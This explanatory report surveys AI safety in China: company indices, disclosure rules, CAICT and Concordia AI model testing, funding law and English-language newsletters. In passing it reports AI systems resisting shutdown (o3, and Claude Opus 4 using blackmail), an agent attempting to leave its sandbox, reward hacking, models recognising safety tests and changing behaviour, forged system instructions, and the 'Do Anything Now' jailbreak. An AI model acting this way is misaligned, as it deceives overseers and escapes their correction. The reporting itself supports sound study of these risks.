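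The Future of Life Institute's index does compare companies from different countries on one scale. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek failed, as did xAI in the US and Mistral in France. Those three and Alibaba didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers relied on public material to grade them. This index, too, penalises a company that works carefully but discloses little. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and a reviewer with other priorities might weight the indicators differently.

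### Telling the state and telling the public

Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but don't require public disclosure. Colville points out that the US has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, and OpenAI and Anthropic described their recent incidents without one.

The difference in practice could still be large. In the Hugging Face case, the public heard about the attack from Hugging Face before OpenAI published its own account. If a Chinese company's agent broke into another Chinese company, both companies would have reason to report it to the authorities, but neither would have to disclose it publicly. Colville therefore considers public disclosure less reliable in China, whether from the developer or the victim.

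TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025. According to Concordia AI's summary, they cover harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and sort incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the social harm. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below. Companies are supposed to prepare response teams, monitor their systems, contain incidents (for example, by suspending the service) and notify regulators of significant ones.

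This scheme has no clear category for an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks someone else. Concordia AI's examples of cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading it with requests, are attacks on the AI system. The guidelines contain only brief references to attacks that use AI and none to loss of control. A company could still use the same procedures for such an incident, but its staff would have to work out the category and severity while it was happening.

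Regulations on software vulnerabilities, in force since 2021, limit publication more directly. They give the maker of a network product two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry. They also forbid people who find a flaw from passing undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Foreign security researchers have worried that state hackers could learn of flaws from these reports before anyone fixes them.

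AI models that find many flaws quickly make these rules more important. Z.ai published a ledger of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said it listed only those that were already public. The company later removed the ledger and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that the government can block disclosures a company wants to make. The ledger was some of the best evidence of what the model could do, so its removal makes it harder to check Z.ai's reasons for delaying the release of the model's weights.

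### Whether the companies treat safety as compliance

Critics often say that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance, running the tests that regulators ask for, sometimes with help from firms that sell compliance services, and doing little else. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT surveyed benchmarks and concluded that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

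Companies' technical papers don't fit this description well. No rule required DeepSeek to report that its agent had tried to forge system instructions, or Alibaba to publish Qwen3.8's attempts to leave its sandbox. Z.ai's delay also seems to have been voluntary. But companies have commercial reasons to study reward hacking, because customers won't pay for a coding agent that fakes its results, and Z.ai's delay brought it publicity as a supporter of defenders.

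Compliance explains well why companies test their models for political content, and commercial need explains much of their work on reward hacking. Neither gives a company much reason to check whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, and there are few public results on that question. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* recommends an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped to draft a model AI law. According to the interview, Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

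According to Concordia AI, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek joined Zhang and other legal experts in urging Chinese developers, in an article for *Science*, to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about how they make frontier systems safe. The two employees don't speak for their companies, but their employers probably knew they were signing the article.

Compliance motivates American companies too. The Future of Life Institute links the recent updates to their frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU. If that is right, a Chinese rule requiring tests for severe risks would probably do more than another pledge.

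### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT's largest published test shows what testing under such a requirement might find. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models in ordinary language to write code, and also asked them to change existing code and explain code. They looked for harmless malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for help with attacks.

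CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. The worst results came from requests in ordinary language. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When testers asked them to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

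A control group would make these figures easier to interpret, because some non-experts can find working attack code with a search engine. The extra danger from a model is only the difference between the success rates with and without it. Still, about one success in three is a high rate for people without training, and better models since then have presumably made the attacks more capable and easier to get.

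CAICT did not say which model received which rating. Only four models were rated low or controllable, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high. The totals don't show whether the two worst-rated models were Alibaba's, Zhipu's or DeepSeek's.

Other results in the CAICT report that ChinAI translated are just as hard to use. CAICT found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced 200% more harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. The rate tripled, but the percentage doesn't show whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, which would warrant very different responses.

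CAICT did name DeepSeek R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so a filter that checks only the final answer can miss this material. The same report says researchers at Peking University found that R1 kept reasoning without stopping when they entered the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree". An attacker could use prompts like that to waste a provider's computing power.

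For ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still maintained, including one that the SuperCLUE group had launched in September 2023. CAICT's was clearly the most regularly updated. He first thought that its scope had shrunk, but he withdrew that criticism after finding its detailed tests of coding models.

The February 2026 version is broader. Concordia AI reports that it covers frontier safety and the use of AI in sectors such as energy, as well as content, applications and resistance to attacks. The frontier part includes deception, loss of control, self-awareness and dangerous misuse. CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise results. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to enter, so readers will learn little about the industry from the certificates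 unless CAICT also publishes how many models failed.

All of these tests are reliable only if a model behaves the same way in use as it does when tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes experiments by Neo Research which suggest that some Chinese models recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour. This would make both the compulsory content assessments and CAICT's less reliable. Neo Research also tried a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", which tells a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6, so Chinese companies differ in how well they protect their models, even against well-known attacks.

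### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI names the models it tests. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in November 2025, tracks models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

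In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score from a set of benchmarks. The capability tests measure what the model could help someone do, such as exploit a software flaw or correct a laboratory procedure. The safety tests measure, among other things, how often it refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks and how honest it is. The risk index combines the two scores, so a very capable model with a low safety score gets a high index.

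Concordia AI also identifies a "risk Pareto frontier". A model is on it if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Take three invented models:

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 80 | No, because A is more capable and less safe |
| C | 50 | 55 | Yes, because no model is less safe |

Suppose a company then releases model D, with a capability score of 85 and a safety score of 58. D replaces A on the frontier because it is more capable and slightly less safe, while C stays. Most of the models on the real frontier in November 2025 were reasoning models like D, which scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

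Concordia AI tracks risk over time using the highest index that any model has reached so far. If the record in one area was 40 and a new model scores 60, the figure rises by 50%, even if every other company made its models safer that month. The figure can never fall, because a safer model doesn't lower the record. This makes sense for open-weight models, whose copies stay in circulation, but it doesn't show how risky the typical model is.

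Over the year before the first report, the record index score rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The best scores on three cyber benchmarks rose by 28%, 60% and 66%. Two of these increases were larger than the cyber index's, possibly because safety scores offset part of the gain in capability or because no single model held all three benchmark records.

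Results varied within both China and the US. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk, then improved. Risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan in the biological area and for xAI's Grok in loss of control.

Many models had weak safeguards. On one biological benchmark, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, while 35% refused less than 20%. Against 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, but only Claude and GPT models did so consistently. On honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Dishonesty is indirect evidence, since a model can give false answers without trying to escape human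 control.

Open-weight and closed models had similar safety levels overall, though open ones scored lower on biology. This comparison probably makes open models look safer than they are, because Concordia AI's safety scores apply to models as released, and someone who wants to misuse an open model can first train away its refusals.

The report for the first quarter of 2026, released in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI. One plausible reason is that companies know more about training a model to refuse dangerous questions than about making an agent honest when it could score better by cheating. DeepSeek and Alibaba describe the cheating problem in their own papers.

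Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July. Its update on 12 August reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In the first report, the largest rise was 50% in a year. A large part of the jump may be real, because models became much better at hacking and at long tasks in the meantime. But a new version can also change the tests or the scale, so the old and new figures may not be quite comparable. Running some of the 2025 models through version 2.0 would show how much of the rise came from the models.

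## Independent organisations and how they are funded

Concordia AI, which runs the risk monitor, is the best known of a very small number of AI safety organisations in China that don't belong to the government, a university or an AI developer. Scarce funding is a large part of the reason there are so few. Chinese donors give relatively little and favour causes officials already approve of, the law makes it hard to receive foreign donations, and state research grants go mostly to universities. Anyone who wants to start such an organisation will probably need a host institution, paying customers or a base outside mainland China.

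### Concordia AI

In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse described how he came to found Concordia AI. He started in AI at Tsinghua about ten years ago, then became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. Back in Beijing, he helped BAAI write ethical principles for AI, and he founded Concordia AI at about that time. He had also worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI.

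Concordia AI's legal form is unclear. Tse calls it an "independent social enterprise", while the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* describes it as a startup. China has no national legal category for social enterprises, so they have to register as something else, usually a company or a non-profit. The name Concordia AI still used in October 2023, Concordia Consulting, suggests a company, but that is a guess. Its legal form would affect which foreign money it could lawfully accept.

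Public profiles of Concordia AI don't give its donors, budget or number of staff. It helps AI companies write safety frameworks and advises government bodies, and it may or may not charge for either service. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does safety research and convenes international meetings, is much more open. Its page *We are committed to transparency* has its tax filings for 2022 to 2024 and its policy of charging the model developers it works with. Concordia AI should publish similar information because it scores named companies' models, and readers have good reason to ask whether any of those companies pay it.

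An autumn 2025 job listing on an effective altruism website, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, gives a rough idea of Concordia AI's costs. It offered US$76,000–108,000 a year for a biosecurity researcher who would spend at least 70% of the year in the Beijing office. An AI system wrote the listing's text, so the details may be slightly off. Ten people on that scale would cost about $0.8–1.1 million a year before rent and travel.

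Tse divides Concordia AI's work into three parts: taking part in the committees that write national standards, working with laboratories and companies, and bringing Chinese and foreign experts together. Concordia AI reported, for example, that its July 2026 forum at the World AI Conference featured Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. Kwan Yee Ng manages its work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track 2 dialogues, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, and she helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Concordia AI has also advertised a job in its Singapore office studying AI governance in Southeast Asia and drafting recommendations for international bodies (Concordia AI's *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*).

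When the podcast's host asked whether Concordia AI was "the FAR.AI of China", Tse agreed that the two had much in common but pointed to Concordia AI's role in national policy and standards. Because of that role, foreigners can reach Chinese officials and laboratories through Concordia AI, but it also depends on the goodwill of people whose rules and models it assesses. Tse remarked that technology and policy circles are closely connected in Chinese cities, which must make that goodwill easier to win but also make losing it more damaging.

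### Other organisations

The others can be as small as AI Governance Exchange. Yuanyuan Sun, a former machine learning engineer, and Jeffery Wang, a former policy researcher at ByteDance, founded it to help Western and Chinese AI experts work together. Sun's proposal on Manifund, a website where people donate to projects, was for $20,000 (*AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*). The founders had raised nothing in the previous 12 months and were living on savings.

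Their budget is a useful guide for anyone with a similar plan. Registering a non-profit in Singapore would cost about $5,000: $2,000 for incorporation and legal advice, $1,500 for a local director, $1,000 for bookkeeping and other company services, and $500 for an address. They wanted another $7,000 for a month of travel, desk space and meetings, and $8,000 to pay themselves for that month. They raised $12,365, enough for the registration and the month's expenses, leaving $365 for pay.

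Sun chose Singapore because it is independent of both governments, and she argues that a group there can take on work too sensitive for Chinese organisations. She also turned down fiscal sponsorship, where an existing charity receives donations for a new project, because the group would have had to register in the US. The disadvantage of Singapore is that the group is far from the Chinese laboratories its founders want to influence.

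A few other bodies look independent at first. CnAISDA is a state-backed network, but Nick Corvino's ChinaTalk essay uses it as the first example of China's independent safety organisations, which he describes as generally thinly staffed or financially opaque. Both descriptions fit CnAISDA. Zeng Yi, who lists Long-term AI among his affiliations, is also affiliated with a city institute and a state academy. It's hard to tell from outside whether Long-term AI has its own staff or money.

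### The Charity Law

China's modern charitable sector grew quickly after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, and scandals soon damaged it. The best known was in 2011, when a young woman called Guo Meimei showed off luxury goods online while claiming a connection to the Red Cross. Several people told Corvino privately that they were still reluctant to donate because of corruption.

The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. In return, it gives them a clearer legal status and rules on tax and fundraising. A 2023 amendment added a clause to Article 4 that puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. EconoTimes dates the clause correctly, but Corvino presents it as part of the 2016 law. The original Article 4 required charity to be lawful, voluntary, honest and non-profit, and did not mention the Party. The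 Party already controlled charities before 2023, but the amendment made this more explicit in the law.

In practice the government wants private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, and does not want charities to become independent political organisations. A foundation that pays for doctoral scholarships in AI safety fits these aims. Supporting a group that campaigns for slower AI development would be risky for a donor, because the campaign would contradict government policy. Most donors also stay with familiar causes. Health received 37% of Chinese donations in 2023, education 25% and scientific research about 10%.

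### The Overseas NGO Law

The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, probably matters more for AI safety, because most of the world's donors to this field are outside China. It gives a foreign non-profit two ways to work on the mainland, and the police oversee both:

- *A registered office.* The non-profit finds a Chinese government body willing to sponsor it, registers with the police and opens its own bank account.
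- *A temporary activity.* The non-profit finds a Chinese partner, which files the project with the police and receives the money in its own bank account, where it must account for it separately. The partner has to be a state body, a public institution such as a university, or a registered non-profit. A company doesn't qualify. The activity can last a year at most.

A foreign non-profit that uses neither may not work in China or pay someone there to act for it.

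The effect on Chinese charities was large. Shawn Shieh, a researcher whom Corvino cites, found that many went from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% from Chinese sources within a few years. A charity that builds schools can replace foreign money by appealing to local companies, but an AI safety group has few Chinese donors to turn to.

### Where $100,000 would go

Suppose a foreign foundation wants to give $100,000 to three people in Beijing who test AI models for dangerous behaviour and have registered a small company.

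If the foundation opens an office, it can bring the money into China, but running the office would use most of it. One employee at the bottom of Concordia AI's advertised salary range would cost $76,000, leaving $24,000 for rent, accountants and the three researchers. An office makes sense only for a funder that plans to spend much more over many years. The plan could also fail at the first step, because the office needs a government sponsor and no government body is obliged to act as one.

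For a temporary activity, a university laboratory might agree to be the partner. It files the project, receives the $100,000 and spends it on the agreed work. It could hire the three researchers for the year or pay for the computing time they need, but their company doesn't receive the money because it can't be the partner. When the filing expires, they need a new one. If the researchers had registered as a non-profit, they could have been the partner and received the money directly, though still only for the project they filed.

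The foundation might consider buying a report from the company for $100,000. An ordinary purchase for the foundation's own use is probably fine, but a grant disguised as a purchase could break the rule against paying someone to act for an unregistered foreign non-profit. The foundation should consult a Chinese lawyer first, and the researchers should consult their own because they live in China.

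Sending the money to a Singapore organisation would be much easier. At AI Governance Exchange's prices, $100,000 would pay for registration and about six months' work by two people, including travel. But a Singapore non-profit counts as foreign on the mainland, so it would need one of the same two routes to pass the money on to Beijing.

The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between scientific research institutes, to separate rules. A foundation could therefore support a foreign professor's joint project with a Chinese laboratory. This is often the simplest arrangement for technical research, but it helps existing laboratories and does not help create an independent one.

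### Is money the bottleneck?

Corvino argues that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is "not ideological but material". He disagrees both with people who think China doesn't care about AI risk and with those who think it has been won over. A graduate in China who cares about AI risk, he writes, is still expected to find a "real" job eventually. He compares giving in the two countries:

| | China | US |
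|---|---|---|
| Charitable donations, 2023 | about $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Billionaires' total wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

American donations were about 27 times as large as Chinese donations, and nearly 80 times as large when counting only individual donors. The gap in individual giving matters more for a field like AI safety, because a company usually wants its donations to please customers and officials, while one rich person can support an idea that almost everyone else finds strange.

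Corvino estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety. That would be about 13–30% of what Chinese donors gave to scientific research of every kind in 2023, which was 14.6 billion yuan, or about $2 billion. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

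He also predicts that the Western total will pass $1 billion next year, after companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since gone public. But Chen also suspects that the main donors' wealth depends heavily on AI companies, so a crash could shrink their giving. Either way, the Overseas NGO Law would keep most of the new money out of China.

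Ten groups with $2 million a year each would need $20 million, less than 0.1% of what Chinese donors already give, so the total amount of giving explains less than it seems to. Corvino says that one or two interested billionaires would be enough. He blames the structure of Chinese philanthropy for their absence, but the Charity Law doesn't stop a Chinese billionaire from endowing an AI safety centre at Tsinghua, and officials favour gifts to education and science. If many rich people in China were worried about AI and only the law kept them from funding independent groups, several should have made large gifts of this kind. The published donation figures are too broad to show whether any have. It seems likely that few rich people in China care much about the problem, which is closer to the ideological explanation than Corvino allows. The legal obstacles are also political, since the state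 created them partly to limit independent advocacy.

Corvino's phrase "basically no money" refers to independent organisations; the wider field receives some state funding. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) gives out about $4.5 billion a year across all subjects, roughly half as much as its American equivalent, according to *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #7* reported on government funding for safety and alignment research, and the newsletter covered safety funding again in October 2026. University groups, which make up most of the field, could hardly keep publishing without some support.

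Individual grants are fairly small, though. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan*, a notice covering AI, quantum technology and other areas, describes one programme with about five three-year projects at 2 million yuan each and about four at 3–5 million. Two million yuan over three years is a little over $90,000 a year, about the salary of one researcher at Concordia AI, though a professor could support several doctoral students with it. The NSFC's priorities are also mostly outside AI safety. A call in early 2026 favoured using AI for scientific discovery, including fusion energy research, according to the University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026).

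SCCEI reports that scientists need an NSFC grant to get tenure, and the number of new science and engineering PhDs is growing nearly three times as fast as the number of newly funded researchers. Young academics therefore have a strong reason to propose what the foundation already wants. This supports Corvino's argument that independent groups can spend years on a question that no government or company considers important. I think it is his best argument, though it is easy to overlook among the dollar figures. When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, such questions made up most of the field.

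The shortage of independent groups in China probably limits unusual research more than it limits advice to the government. Nearly all the experts behind CnAISDA work for established institutions, yet the Carnegie Endowment suggests that they may already have affected how Xi Jinping thinks about catastrophic risk.

### Founding, joining or funding a group

Each legal form rules out some sources of money, so it makes sense for a founder to choose the form before fundraising. A registered non-profit can accept donations and act as the partner for a foreign project, but it works under official supervision. A company can start selling services straight away but can't receive a foreign grant through the temporary route. It can also look for investors. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the Chinese state has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures.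 Foreign investors are harder to find. Their share of Chinese venture deals by value fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, and American rules now prohibit some investments in Chinese AI firms.

Someone thinking of joining a small group should ask who funds it and how many months of salaries it has in the bank. A funder should ask potential Chinese recipients whether they want foreign money, since accepting it means paperwork with the police and perhaps unwelcome attention. A grant for a one-year project with a willing university is a sensible first step.

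### Companies that sell safety services

Chinese regulation creates customers for commercial firms, giving them a source of income that independent non-profits lack. Companies must file any public generative AI service that can influence opinion with the CAC, the internet regulator. There have been more than 6,000 filings, 67 of them from Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Every filing, whether from Alibaba or a five-person start-up, requires a safety assessment of over 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms and a large bank of test questions.

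ChinaTalk's writer posed as a student start-up from Peking University and contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping website, who quoted 15,000–80,000 yuan (about $2,000–11,000) for a full filing. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the review to take about four months and promised a full refund if the CAC rejected them. The start-up would still have to fix its model. The fee mostly buys paperwork, along with the seller's claimed knowledge of why filings fail. That knowledge could be worth the price, since a rejected company may have to start again and wait up to a year to launch. Some local governments offer subsidies to companies that have filed, though often with further conditions.

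Larger firms sell technical services as well as help with paperwork. RealAI offers adversarial testing, content filters and monitoring after launch, and it publishes research on interpretability and loss of control. BotSmart sells help with filings and tests of "ideological alignment", as well as an AI pen. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase offer similar services. Z.ai has said that it uses NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities before release, so some customers pay for work on severe risks. It is unclear how many do, because RealAI wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has.

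BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market was worth 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028, growing by 22.3% a year. That increase would actually require growth of about 28% a year. The 2024 figure also looks far too high. If each of the 6,000 filings had cost 80,000 yuan in outside help, the total would be 480 million yuan, about half a percent of BotSmart's figure. BotSmart must be counting much else, presumably including ordinary cybersecurity. ChinaTalk is also sceptical, partly because a start-up that builds on an approved open-weight model has less to check.

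Demand for deeper testing will depend on what regulators require. So far they have concentrated on political and social content, which a list of blocked words and a set of test questions may be enough to check. An agent that can make payments or run other software needs testers who try to make it misbehave. China already relies on security assessments and outside testing, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The mandatory standard for agents could turn tests for loss of control into a paid service. Commercial firms would then compete with CAICT, which will issue certificates for its own tests, according to ChinAI.

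The weakness of paid testing is that the customer wants to pass. A seller who refunds the fee after a rejection has a good reason to find whatever the CAC would object to, but no reason to look for dangers that the CAC doesn't check for. Research on those dangers will still need grants or donations.

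## Newsletters and reports that track AI in China

Most news about Chinese AI safety reaches foreign readers through a few English-language newsletters. AI Safety in China, from Concordia AI, is the best place to start because it covers research, regulation and diplomacy together. But Concordia AI also advises officials and companies and works with many of the researchers it writes about, so readers need a second source. AI Under Heaven is a good choice because its author is much more sceptical, and ChinAI is another because it translates Chinese writing.

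### What each source is good for

Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of Concordia AI's newsletter. Since September 2026 Concordia AI has published a brief about every two weeks, with an occasional longer piece on subjects such as open-weight models. The briefs usually summarise a document and then interpret it under a separate heading, so readers can judge the two separately. In November 2025, for example, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting the deployment of a dangerous model. Concordia AI adds under "Implications" that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the proposal may not mean that the Chinese state is moving towards such a system.

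The China AI Bulletin covers similar ground and adds company releases, chips and export controls. According to Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, its writers work from government filings, standards and other Chinese primary sources, so it is useful for catching what Concordia AI may have missed. Its publisher, the Safe AI Forum, is also involved in the field it covers. It is an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, and it co-hosted the 2024 Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

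Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI is the best way to read a Chinese text at length. Ding highlights a few points in the newsletter and links to a longer translation. His subscribers often choose the text by vote, so an important document can go untranslated. Their tastes are fairly serious, though. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding says he was hoping for an article about people who resist AI, but his readers voted overwhelmingly for a white paper. Stanford's DigiChina also translates policy documents, and its translation of the 2017 national AI plan is still useful.

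ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast run by Jordan Schneider, is better on what people in China say outside official documents. Its article *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, by Nick Corvino, draws on private conversations in Beijing. Another, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates parts of a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September 2026. Liu expects AI to match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that runs models efficiently on chips. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him. He also compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, and most commenters on Chinese technology forums supported him. A newsletter that covered only regulations and papers would probably miss this anger, which matters to anyone planning a joint project.

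The Trivium China Podcast comes from a consultancy that advises businesses and investors on Chinese policy. Andrew Polk hosts it, and Kendra Schaefer often explains technology policy. They are good at working out what a government announcement will mean in practice. Schaefer's team also writes a daily update on technology policy for Trivium's subscribers.

Alex Colville writes AI Under Heaven for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, from July 2026, he explains that he will use primary sources to follow how China uses AI in its domestic and international strategies. He writes a lot about censorship, state influence and what companies don't disclose. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter from China Media Project, has a similar outlook, partly because Colville covered AI for China Media Project for two years before he joined ASPI. Agreement between the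 two newsletters may therefore reflect only his opinion.

The China x AI Reference List provides background reading on chips, talent and military AI as well as safety, and includes comments on many of the readings. Four volunteers compiled it from readings for a six-week discussion group and updated it in 2025. It is now more than a year out of date on regulation, but most of its material on how the Chinese state works should last longer.

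| Source | Who writes and pays for it | Frequency | Latest known activity | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety in China | Concordia AI, which doesn't publish its donors | About every two weeks | 29 October 2026 | Safety research and policy together |
| China AI Bulletin | Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit | Fortnightly | Check the date of the newest issue | A second digest of primary sources |
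| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, with voluntary payments from readers | "(Sometimes) weekly" | First half of 2026 | Long translations |
| ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider and contributors | Frequent | October 2026 | Reporting and interviews |
| AI Under Heaven | Alex Colville at ASPI | No fixed schedule | October 2026 | Scepticism about official claims |
| Lingua Sinica | China Media Project, with money from readers | Irregular on AI | Late 2025 | Propaganda, censorship and its own tests of chatbots |
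| Trivium China Podcast | Trivium China, a consultancy | Weekly, plus shorter episodes | Autumn 2026 | What new policies mean in practice |
| DigiChina | A Stanford project | Irregular | 2025 | Archive of translated policy |
| China x AI Reference List | Volunteers | Meant to be yearly | 2025 | Background reading |

### Two CAICT reports with nearly the same name

CAICT published a report on AI safety on 24 November 2025 and another on AI safety *governance* in January 2026. ChinAI gives both titles with 2025 in them. Ding covered the January report first, in ChinAI #343, and the November one in #351. Concordia AI covered the November report in AI Safety in China #24, which therefore overlaps very little with ChinAI #343. Readers who compare those two issues may wrongly think that Ding and Concordia AI interpreted the same document in completely different ways.

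The right comparison is between #24 and #351. Ding calls the report a 40-page PDF and Concordia AI says it has 58 pages, but both list the same ratings for the same 15 coding models, so they almost certainly read the same report.

| Subject in the November report | AI Safety in China #24 | ChinAI #351 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of 15 coding models | Ratings, and results for each kind of task | Ratings, and detailed results for the two worst models |
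| How to rank risks | Explained | Left out |
| Models that resist alignment or become self-aware | Mentioned | Left out |
| Flaws in DeepSeek R1 | Left out | Described |
| More harmful output from a 2025 model under attack | Left out | Described |
| No discussion of biological or nuclear risks | Noted as surprising | Left out |

Ding, who had read about half the report by then, highlighted concrete test results, such as the prompt that makes R1 reason without stopping. He added that random garbled characters can do the same. Concordia AI focused more on what the report implies about severe risks, including how CAICT would set priorities.

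CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are less severe but likely, and the technology is mature, so they get medium priority. Loss of control over a very general AI would be extremely severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, so it gets medium-to-low priority.

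This method can rank rare catastrophes too low. Suppose a data leak does 1 unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening, while a loss-of-control accident does 1,000 units and has a 1% chance. The expected harm is 0.9 units for the leak and 10 for the accident, so the accident should come first. Technological maturity is also an odd reason to postpone work, because developers can often change a system more easily before it is finished. CAICT does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but someone who read only #351 would not know that CAICT had ranked these risks.

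The January report shows why it is worth opening the Chinese original. Ding worked from a version in slides. Besides the black-market tools and low-quality posts, he picked out a chess game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made a series of illegal moves and won. The full Chinese text, which is on CAICT's website, contains a passage on models that resist human control, with these examples:

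- Palisade Research, an American group, told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down. The model still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 tests.
- Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being shut down in up to 84% of runs of one safety test.
- Reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters, and agents with memory, behaved more safely in tests and then went back to their usual behaviour.

Ding mentions none of this in his takeaways. It somewhat changes the picture of CAICT, which gave loss of control a fairly low priority in November but by January was describing shutdown resistance in a guide for ordinary companies. CAICT also recommends ways to catch a deceptive model, such as confusing it about whether it is being tested or in real use, and watching its reasoning as well as its answers. It credits these methods to organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. Ding's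 main conclusion was that Chinese experts follow foreign work closely, and this passage supports it better than the examples he chose.

The original also shows which models CAICT names. In the passage on resistance to control, all the named models are American. CAICT doesn't name the largest reasoning model in the third example, which may well be DeepSeek R1, since R1 has 671 billion parameters. It also didn't name the Chinese coding models that did worst in its own tests. The names alone are therefore not good evidence that American models misbehave more.

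CAICT's footnote for the 84% figure cites an American trade magazine rather than Anthropic, which ran the test. Anthropic's own account is a better source to quote because it describes the unusual scenario that produced the number.

According to the report, AI safety at Chinese companies usually belongs to one business unit, but managing AI also involves the research, IT and legal departments, and a small department has little influence over a large corporate group. The report also notes that test results from different institutions are hard to compare and that companies have no shared channel for information about vulnerabilities. The number of companies that had joined the voluntary pledge had risen to 22, and 18 had published accounts of what they were doing to keep it.

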